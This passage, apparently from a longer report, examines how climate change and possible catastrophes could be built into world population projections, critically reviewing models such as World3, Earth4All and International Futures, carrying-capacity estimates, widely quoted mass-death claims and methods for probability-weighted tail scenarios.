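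Other economists have found larger effects. Budolfson and colleagues object that one study compares populations of 8 to 12 billion in 2060, although the UN's 95% range for that year is only 9.7 to 10.7 billion. Another study found that lower fertility could cut yearly emissions by 35% by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues accept that this could be correct, but say most of the century's greenhouse gases would already be in the air. The Musk Foundation, whose founder campaigns for higher birth rates, paid for part of their work. But anyone can check their argument about timing with the formula, and it doesn't depend on their more debatable estimates of how population affects innovation.

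Even the direction of population's effect on temperature is uncertain in the very long run. If countries eventually remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, a larger population could share the cost and remove the gas faster. A world with more people might then be warmer at first and cooler later.

The feedback is negligible in the worked example. If a 90% difference in population changes warming by 0.08°C, a 6% difference would change it by roughly 0.005°C. A one-way model is therefore good enough for most projections. The exception is a very large loss of population within the next few decades, while emissions per person are still high.

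### The narrow range of populations in emissions scenarios

Most emissions scenarios cover only a small part of the possible range of population. *How demographic uncertainty is modelled in mitigation scenarios*, a summary of work by Sara Giarola and colleagues, examines the database of more than 2,000 scenarios behind the IPCC's last report on cutting emissions. SSP2 accounts for 82% of them, and each of the other four pathways for less than 4%. The middle half of the scenarios had world populations between the 5th and 20th percentiles of the UN's 2022 projections, so most assumed fewer people than the UN thought likely.

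Giarola and colleagues conclude that climate policies based on these scenarios may not be robust, and they want modellers to use more extreme pathways such as SSP3. Their point about the narrow range still holds, but the direction of the error is now less clear. IIASA has since raised its SSP2 population projection, the UN has lowered its own, and the latest fertility estimates suggest an even smaller population. New work should therefore test small populations as well as large ones. The new CMIP7 scenarios are a little more varied, as three of the seven use a pathway other than SSP2.

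The narrow range is a bigger problem for estimates of harm than for estimates of warming. Budolfson and colleagues found that doubling the population by 2200 hardly changes the warming. But it roughly doubles the number of people exposed to a given heatwave.

### ANEMI3 and International Futures

Few models connect climate and population in both directions. In *ANEMI3*, Breach and Simonovic (2021) compare eight models of the economy and environment, six of which take population from an outside projection. Their own model, also called ANEMI3, calculates population instead.

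ANEMI3 treats the world as one region with four age groups and runs from 1980 to 2100. Food supply, water stress, extreme temperatures, pollution, crowding and income change life expectancy or fertility. The model calculates each effect from a look-up table, which lists a multiplier for each of several levels of a factor such as food per person, and interpolates between them. More people produce more emissions and pollution, which raise death rates and reduce harvests. The food and pollution parts come from WORLD3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*.

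Breach and Simonovic acknowledge that the tables could be very uncertain, but they tested only small changes to them. In 200 runs, they varied the effects of water stress, income, food and pollution on population by up to 10% either way, and got a world population of 9.3 to 9.9 billion in 2100. The population settings they varied did not include the effect of temperature on deaths. Earlier estimates of heat deaths differ by far more than 10%, and even the direction of the effect on births is in doubt. The 0.6 billion range therefore shows only that small changes in the tables have small effects, and does not establish the population of 2100 to within a few percent.

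The modelers also adjusted life expectancy and fertility settings until the model reproduced past population. Its good fit to the historical record is therefore weak evidence that the links to climate are right, especially at temperatures outside that record. The model leaves out migration, and because it has only one region, it can't show that Niger may lose people while Norway gains them. To find climate's contribution, a user would have to run the model again with the temperature links switched off.

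International Futures, a model developed at the University of Denver, is much more detailed. It covers 188 countries, follows people by single year of age and divides deaths among 15 groups of causes. In the model, climate change affects crops, economic growth and inequality. Poor harvests leave more children underweight, which raises their risk of dying from diarrhoea, malaria and respiratory infections. Slower growth raises death rates more generally. Births depend on schooling, infant deaths and contraceptive use. Contraceptive use rises with income, so climate damage that keeps a country poor tends to raise births as well as deaths. The model takes migration from other projections, so migration doesn't respond to climate automatically.

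To deal with the overlap between income and hunger, the model first estimates death rates from income, schooling and other broad conditions. It then compares undernutrition with the level expected under those conditions and adjusts the death rates only for the difference. A demographer could use the same method in a simpler projection.

Its links are still uncertain. Many are estimated by comparing rich and poor countries at a single point in time, which is also a weakness of the gravity models of migration. The modellers assume that the added risk of death for an underweight child is the same in every country and every future year, which ignores possible improvements in treatment. They also use judgement to set some of the speeds at which countries converge.

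International Futures can include the effects of climate change, but researchers who recently used it to extend the SSPs switched those effects off, in keeping with the rule that SSPs should leave them out. Their version of SSP2 has a population of 10.3 billion in 2080 and 8.3 billion in 2150.

### How accurate past projections have been

One way to judge the size of any climate effect is to compare it with the past errors of UN projections. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared old projections, mainly by the UN and the World Bank, with later population estimates.

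| Projection | Error |
|---|---|
| World in 2000, projected in 1958 | 3.6% too high |
| World in 2000, projected in 1968 | 7% too high |
| Countries, 5 years ahead | Under 5% on average |
| Countries, 30 years ahead | 17% on average |
| Countries with under 1 million people, 20 years ahead | 19% on average |
| Countries with at least 100 million people, 20 years ahead | 4% on average |
| Middle East and North Africa, 25 years ahead | Almost 25% on average |

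Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) reports even smaller errors for world population. Most of the UN's projections since 1968 were within 1% to 2% of its latest estimates, and none differed by more than 5%. The 7% error in the table conflicts with that 5% maximum, perhaps because the UN has since revised its estimates of past population.

World population projections are fairly accurate partly because errors for individual countries cancel out. Errors about climate may cancel less, since a mistake about how people respond to heat would skew the projections for many hot countries in the same direction. Neither comparison is much of a guide to accuracy 75 years ahead. The UN Population Division lowered its projection for 2100 by 6% in a single decade, as much as the combined effect of the additional deaths and missing births in the worked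 example.

Some of the national errors came from wrong estimates of the starting population. Nigeria's 1991 census cut estimates of its population by almost 30%. In a country with such poor data, a new census could change the projection for 2100 more than a better climate model would.

The 13% loss after 75 years in the worked example is smaller than the average error in a country's projected population after 30 years, so nobody could tell from a country's total population in 2056 whether the climate part of a projection was right. It would be more useful to compare each component with observations, such as the number of people who died in a heatwave or left after a drought.

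That isn't a good reason to leave climate out, because an omitted effect that always works in one direction builds up, while random errors can cancel. The UN's projections for 2000 were all too high, largely because fertility in several countries fell faster than expected, though nearly all were within 4% of the world total. A new cause of death can badly distort a regional projection while hardly affecting the world total. In sub-Saharan Africa, 20-year projections overestimated life expectancy by almost 5 years, and the National Research Council lists HIV/AIDS among the likely reasons.

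## Allowing for very large losses of population

World population could fall by billions because more people die or because fewer are born, and demographers already project the second. In KC's extension of SSP1, it falls to about 1 billion by 2300 without any catastrophe, because fertility stays below replacement. It could fall faster if fertility elsewhere dropped as low as South Korea's, which is around 0.7 children per woman. Lutz (2024), in *Overshooting global warming and overshooting fertility decline*, finds no established theory that can predict where such a decline in fertility will stop. If women worldwide had 0.75 children each, every generation would be about 36% the size of the last, and births would fall by 95% in three generations.

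None of the main projections includes mass death. The case for including it rests on models in which the environment limits population and on some widely quoted claims about how many people a hotter world could support.

### How World3 produces a collapse

The best-known of these models is World3, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. It links five sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023, *Recalibration of limits to growth*). Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital produces more output to invest in further capital.

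The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* describes a "standard run" in which people's values and the economy keep working as they did before 1970. As mines run down, industry has to spend more of its capital on extracting resources and has less to invest. Eventually investment no longer covers wear and tear, so industry shrinks. Farms lose their fertiliser and fuel, and hospitals lose their supplies. Population keeps growing for a while because of its young age structure, then falls as hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

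The team assumed that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, which they considered optimistic. But if use grows at a constant rate g, a supply that would last S years at today's rate runs out after:

years = ln(1 + g × S) ÷ g

If use grows by 4% a year, a rate chosen here for illustration, the 250-year supply lasts 60 years, and doubling the supply adds only 16 more. When the team doubled the resources in the model, industry kept growing until pollution caused the collapse instead. Adding recycling, which cut the need for new materials to a quarter, didn't prevent collapse either.

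Population growth isn't necessary for the industrial collapse. In another run of *The Limits to Growth*, births equal deaths from 1975 onwards, but industry still grows exponentially, exhausts its resources and collapses.

The declines depend on the combined assumptions that growth continues until something stops it, that resources and the environment's capacity to absorb pollution are limited, and that people respond too late. They depend just as much on how the model treats technology. In the 1972 runs, technology brought one-off improvements. If recycling and substitution instead cut resource use per unit of output by 4% every year, they would cancel 4% growth, and a supply that lasts 250 years at constant use would still last 250 years. A 2005 version of the model added technology that adapts to problems as they arise.

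The team had few data on how pollution affects deaths, so they guessed. They assumed that ten times the pollution of about 1970 would hardly affect life expectancy, but that a hundred times would affect it greatly. They argued that leaving the effect out would be a bigger mistake than guessing its size. The same argument applies to climate in population projections, although a guess that is good enough for a test run may not be good enough for a forecast.

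The team called the exact timing of the collapse "not meaningful" and claimed only to have found the general pattern. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), supporters point out that most runs end in collapse even when the assumptions vary. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because all the runs share the same basic structure.

### Comparing World3 with what happened

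In 2008 and 2012 Graham Turner compared several World3 scenarios with historical data and found that the standard run fitted best. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2020), Branderhorst found that the data were close to all four scenarios tested. The two that fitted best were one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which new technology leads to a milder decline. The data could not yet distinguish these two, because the scenarios diverge mostly after 2020.

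Nebel and colleagues instead adjusted 35 of the model's settings to fit the last 50 years of data. In their version, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. The overall fit improved by 18%, but some of the new settings are hard to believe. The average life of industrial capital rises from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution has an effect rises from 20 years to 116. The share of working-age people in the labour force is 102%. The new version also fits the food data worse than either of the older scenarios they compared it with.

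Population data give almost no help in choosing between the scenarios. World3's error for population is about 2% in the recalibrated version and both older ones, because all three describe the same period of growth. Nebel and colleagues say that the model's relationships hold only until the peak, since a collapse would change how society works. World3 therefore can't be used to project population after a collapse.

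Its dates have not been very accurate either. EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, reports that the original reference run had population peaking at 7 billion in 2030, a number the world passed in 2011. The Seneca Effect blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends* notes that motor vehicle production has not fallen in line with the industrial slump that the recalibrated model showed by 2025.

*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) calculates that world population would fall by 4 billion in 29 years if a limit on carrying capacity suddenly took effect. This result depends on assuming such a limit, and the model provides no reason to expect one to take effect so suddenly.

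### Earth4All

Earth4All, the Club of Rome's successor to World3, produces a large decline in a different way. The Club of Rome's *People and Planet* (2023) gives two scenarios. In "Too Little Too Late", the economy develops much as it has for the past 50 years, and population peaks at 8.6 billion in 2050 before falling to about 7 billion in 2100. "Giant Leap" assumes very large investment in education, equality and poverty reduction, with extreme poverty gone by 2060, and population peaks at 8.5 billion around 2040 before falling to about 6 billion.

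Population falls in these scenarios because birth rates decline as income per person rises, and it falls further in the scenario with better outcomes. A reader who sees only that a Club of Rome model has 3 billion fewer people in 2100 than the UN projects could easily think the model predicts a collapse, when the lower total reflects rising prosperity. The usual way to avoid this misreading is to publish births and deaths alongside the totals.

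### Carrying capacity

Carrying capacity is the population that an environment can support indefinitely under stated technology and consumption. The simplest estimates divide a resource by the amount each person needs:

carrying capacity = sustainable supply ÷ use per person

*Demographic Delusions* (O'Sullivan, 2023) lists several such estimates, mostly between 2 and 3.5 billion. A 1994 estimate of 2 billion is based on energy use of 3 kilowatts per person, which implies a sustainable supply of 6 terawatts. The world now uses roughly 20 terawatts, enough for more than 6 billion people at that rate. The 2 billion figure therefore depends on a judgement about how much energy people can use without serious environmental damage, and the figure would be higher with cleaner energy.

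Estimates for food vary in the same way. O'Sullivan cites a study which calculated that present farming and diets could sustainably feed only 3.4 billion people. The same study found that about 10 billion could eat well within environmental limits if the world transformed its farming, halved food waste and ate much less meat. O'Sullivan doubts that this will happen, but the threefold gap between the estimates comes from differences in farming, food waste and diet.

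A 2004 review by Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld covered 94 estimates, from 51 studies, of how many people the Earth can support. The median was 7.7 billion, and the range ran from 650 million to 288 billion. An average of these estimates is of little use to a demographer because they are based on different assumptions about technology and living standards. Many are also estimates of how many people could live well without damaging the environment. That number isn't a ceiling on population, because a larger population may use up forests or groundwater for decades before its death rate rises.

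### Bradshaw's estimate from growth rates

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, try to avoid such assumptions by using population data alone. They plotted the world's yearly growth rate against its population. From 1800 to 1949, growth sped up as population rose. After 1962 it slowed almost in a straight line, roughly:

growth rate = 0.0285 − 0.0024 × population in billions

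Growth reaches zero at 0.0285 ÷ 0.0024, or about 11.9 billion people. The published range is 11.7 to 12.4 billion, which the world would reach between 2067 and 2076.

They take their "sustainable" figure of 2.5 billion to be the world population at the time of fastest growth before 1950, which they date to 1929–30. World population was then only about 2.1 billion, so it's unclear how they got 2.5. As a check, they calculate that humanity uses the equivalent of 1.7 Earths and that cutting this to half an Earth would allow for 2.35 billion people. A target of one Earth would allow for 4.7 billion.

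The main problem is that growth can slow without a shortage. In ecology, a population near its limit grows more slowly because food or space runs short, so more animals die or fewer breed. Among humans, life expectancy rose while growth slowed, and the slowdown came from falling fertility, as Bradshaw and colleagues acknowledge. Fertility fell as schooling and contraception spread and incomes rose. Growth also slowed earlier in the richer regions, which had the easiest access to food and energy.

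Bradshaw and colleagues reply that environmental pressure can act indirectly, for example if crowding or competition makes people want smaller families. That is possible, but a regression of growth on population can't separate this effect from those of schooling or contraception, because almost anything that rose steadily after 1962 would produce a similar line.

The straight line is also no reason to expect growth to stop at zero. Where fertility stays below replacement, population eventually shrinks, as Japan's already does. The estimated maximum is well above the UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion, so using it as a ceiling would not change the UN's central projection.

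### Where the billion-people claims come from

The claim that a world 4°C warmer could support only a billion people or fewer goes back to remarks by prominent climate scientists. In March 2009 Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, then director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, told a conference in Copenhagen that the planet's carrying capacity would be below 1 billion people. *The New York Times* reported that he was referring to a world about 5°C hotter than in 2009. Later that year Kevin Anderson, then of the Tyndall Centre in Britain, told *The Scotsman* that half a billion people might survive if a world of 9 billion warmed by 4, 5 or 6°C.

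The third claim came from a misheard number. In 2019 *The Guardian* quoted Johan Rockström, by then a director of the Potsdam Institute, as doubting that a world 4°C warmer could accommodate "a billion people or even half of that". The newspaper later corrected "a billion" to "eight billion", which raises the implied population from fewer than a billion to perhaps 4 billion, but the uncorrected quotation still circulates.

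None of these news reports contained a calculation. The remarks were expert opinions from a speech and interviews, and they did not include the yields, diets or death rates that another researcher would need to check them.

In January 2025 Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, with scientists from the University of Exeter, published *Planetary Solvency*, which gives figures that look more precise. News coverage highlighted its figure of more than 4 billion deaths if warming reaches 3°C by 2050. That figure comes from a table that defines levels of severity, each with an amount of warming, a loss of economic output and a number of deaths.

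| Level in the actuaries' table | Warming by 2050 | Deaths | Share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 2°C or more | Over 2 billion | A quarter |
| Extreme | 3°C or more | Over 4 billion | Half |

The round shares in the actuaries' table mark the boundaries between categories, as a hurricane scale does. They do not come from a model of harvests, disease or war. In 2022 a team led by Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's people, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The table uses the same threshold for deaths.

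Read as a forecast, the table implies implausibly many deaths. In the medium emissions scenario, the world reaches 2°C around 2050. Two billion deaths by then would mean about 80 million additional deaths a year, more than the roughly 62 million people who now die annually from all causes. For warming below 2°C, Bressler's curve implies around 100,000 additional deaths a year. That estimate leaves out hunger, disease and war, but nobody has shown that they would make up the difference.

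### The case for studying catastrophe

In the paper *Climate Endgame*, Kemp's team called for research on the worst outcomes but did not estimate their probability. They argued that researchers had studied warming of 3°C or more too little given how likely it was. Such warming is still possible, as the range for 2100 in the new high scenario extends to 4.4°C.

They were most concerned about disasters that cause or worsen one another. Ordinary estimates of climate deaths treat heat, hunger and disease largely one at a time, in countries whose governments and markets still work. A catastrophe could take several routes:

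- **Simultaneous harvest failure.** If several big exporters lose their crops in the same year and others ban exports, importing countries could run out of food even if the world as a whole had enough.
- **Conflict.** Food shortages or disputes over rivers could contribute to a war. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated that smoke from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could block enough sunlight to starve more than 2 billion people, and that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion.
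- **Tipping points.** A shutdown of the Atlantic circulation could shift rainfall across whole continents. A 2021 OECD report found that, combined with 2.5°C of warming, it could remove more than half of the land suitable for growing wheat and maize.

Unlike the billion-people claims, Xia's estimate comes from a calculation. The team simulated the smoke, the cooling and the harvests, then worked out how many people the remaining food could support if countries stopped trading. The estimate is good evidence that billions could starve after a large nuclear war, but it does not measure how much more likely warming would make such a war.

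In a published reply, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that climate research already relied too heavily on extreme emissions scenarios. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Many studies have modelled the effect of very high emissions on a single crop or cause of death, but few have estimated how many people would die if a food crisis led to export bans and war.

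### The record of famine predictions

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, wrote in *The Population Bomb* in 1968 that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock had predicted in *Famine 1975!* that India would be beyond saving. But India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972 as farmers adopted new varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed a few million people in the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted.

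World population has more than doubled since Ehrlich's book, and the average person has more to eat. The famine in China from 1959 to 1961 killed around 30 million people, and no famine since has killed nearly as many. Disaster deaths have also fallen. The World Meteorological Organization counted more than 50,000 deaths a year from weather and floods in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, even though the number of recorded disasters rose.

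These trends are a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats farming methods as fixed. They give less reassurance about famines caused by war and government failure. China's famine was largely the result of government policy, and war brought famine back to Sudan in 2024. The trends also occurred while the world had warmed by little more than 1°C.

The longer record gives a rough idea of how rare very large losses are. Bradshaw and colleagues count at least 27 events since 1800 that each killed a million people or more. Four of them, including the 1918 influenza and the Second World War, each killed at least 30 million. That was still only around 1% to 4% of the world's people in each case, and world population was soon growing again. Two centuries without a 10% loss suggest that such events are rare, but the chance could still be several percent per century. The record is also of little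 use for estimating the risk of nuclear war, which became possible only in 1945.

### Lutz's case for a smaller, better educated population

Wolfgang Lutz, a demographer at IIASA, is optimistic for a different reason. Lutz (2023), in *Population decline will likely become a global trend*, expects low fertility to reduce world population to between 2 and 4 billion by 2200. This smaller population would be well educated, and so healthy and wealthy enough to cope fairly well with moderate warming.

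Much of the argument rests on how education affects people's vulnerability to disasters. Educated people are more likely to understand a warning and plan ahead, and studies in many countries link schooling to fewer disaster deaths. In a comparison that Lutz cites, climate change kills more than five times as many people in SSP3 as in SSP1, even with the same warming. More people are exposed to danger in SSP3, and they are more vulnerable because they are less educated.

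This argument strongly supports making climate deaths depend on schooling in a projection, but it is a weaker reason to exclude catastrophe. Lutz limits the claim to moderate warming, and an educated family can still starve if food imports stop. The smaller population also comes mostly in the 22nd century, after some of the most dangerous decades may have passed. Lutz warns that it might not come at all if countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Afghanistan fail to educate girls.

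### O'Sullivan's criticism of the projections

Jane O'Sullivan, a researcher at the University of Queensland, thinks official projections are complacent. She first argues that they underestimate population growth, because they assume fertility will keep falling as it did in decades when governments promoted family planning. She expects fertility to fall more slowly now that such programmes have less support, and population to pass 10 billion, which she considers too many to feed sustainably.

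Events since then have mostly contradicted this forecast for the world as a whole. O'Sullivan (2016), in *Population Projections*, expected the UN's next revision to be higher again, but it was almost unchanged, and the three after that lowered the figure for 2100 from 11.2 billion to 10.2 billion. Her criticism still applies to some countries. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, the UN repeatedly projected a faster fall in fertility than occurred.

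Her second argument, in Population Connection's *Dispelling Demographic Delusions*, is that a projected peak is relevant only if birth rates fall far enough before environmental limits start to raise the death rate, and that no projection can anticipate those limits. She is right about the main projections, because their death rates would not respond to a worldwide food shortage. That is a reason to test the effect of such a shortage separately, but it doesn't show that one is likely at a population of 10 billion.

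O'Sullivan also estimates that reducing world population through more deaths rather than fewer births would take about 100 million additional deaths a year for decades. She was considering a population heading for 28 billion by 2100, which would happen if fertility stayed constant in every country. The fall in fertility since then has made that path very unlikely.

### Tail scenarios and their probabilities

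The safest way to include a catastrophe in a projection is as a separate tail scenario (a low-probability outcome far from the central projection). A catastrophe would barely change the average of all the runs, since a 1% chance of losing 5 billion people lowers that average by only 50 million.

Each scenario needs a cause, a date, deaths by age and an assumption about recovery. Suppose harvests fail in several exporting countries in 2060, food trade stops, and a tenth of every age group dies within two years. If birth and death rates then return to their earlier paths, the world has about 9.2 billion people in 2100 instead of 10.2 billion. The gap is smaller if most of the dead are old and larger if most are children.

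A billion deaths would change the projected population for 2100 by less than the difference between the UN's and Earth4All's projections. A scenario should report deaths as well as the final population, since two scenarios can end with the same population after very different numbers of deaths.

Probabilities for such scenarios have to come from judgement, which researchers can collect systematically. In structured expert judgement, each expert gives a range of values for the unknown quantity and for test questions whose answers the organizers know. The organizers give more weight to experts whose ranges on the test questions were accurate and narrow. In 2019 a team led by Jonathan Bamber used this method with 22 specialists to estimate how much ice sheets could add to sea-level rise.

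Experts on harvests, trade and war each know only part of the route to a catastrophe, so it helps to divide the question. With invented figures:

- chance of at least 4°C of warming by 2100: 10%
- chance of a worldwide food crisis, given that warming: 20%
- chance that a tenth of humanity dies, given that crisis: 25%

The product is 0.5%. If each estimate is half the true value, the true probability is 4%, so the result should be given as a wide range. The calculation also covers only one way that a very large loss of population could happen. A food crisis could happen at 3°C, or after a war that had nothing to do with climate.

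There are a few direct estimates of the total risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that some event would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 9% among people with good records on short-term forecasts and 20% among specialists in particular risks. These estimates cover all causes, so only part of the risk is related to climate. The two groups remained almost as far apart after months of discussion, and nobody has a track record on such questions.

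Even a rough probability lets a forecaster say what the main range leaves out. If p is the chance of a catastrophe that would put the population outside the range, then:

true coverage = stated coverage × (1 − p)

With a 5% chance of such a catastrophe, a 95% range has about a 90% chance of containing the future population. With a 20% chance, the figure is 76%. Catastrophes that would leave the population within the range shouldn't count towards the 5% or 20%.

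A forecaster who can't defend any value of p can still publish the range with a condition, such as "assuming no event kills more than 5% of the world's people". Gerland's team attached a similar condition to the UN's 2014 ranges, but most people who quoted the ranges elsewhere left it out. People are more likely to quote the condition if it appears in the same sentence or chart as the range.
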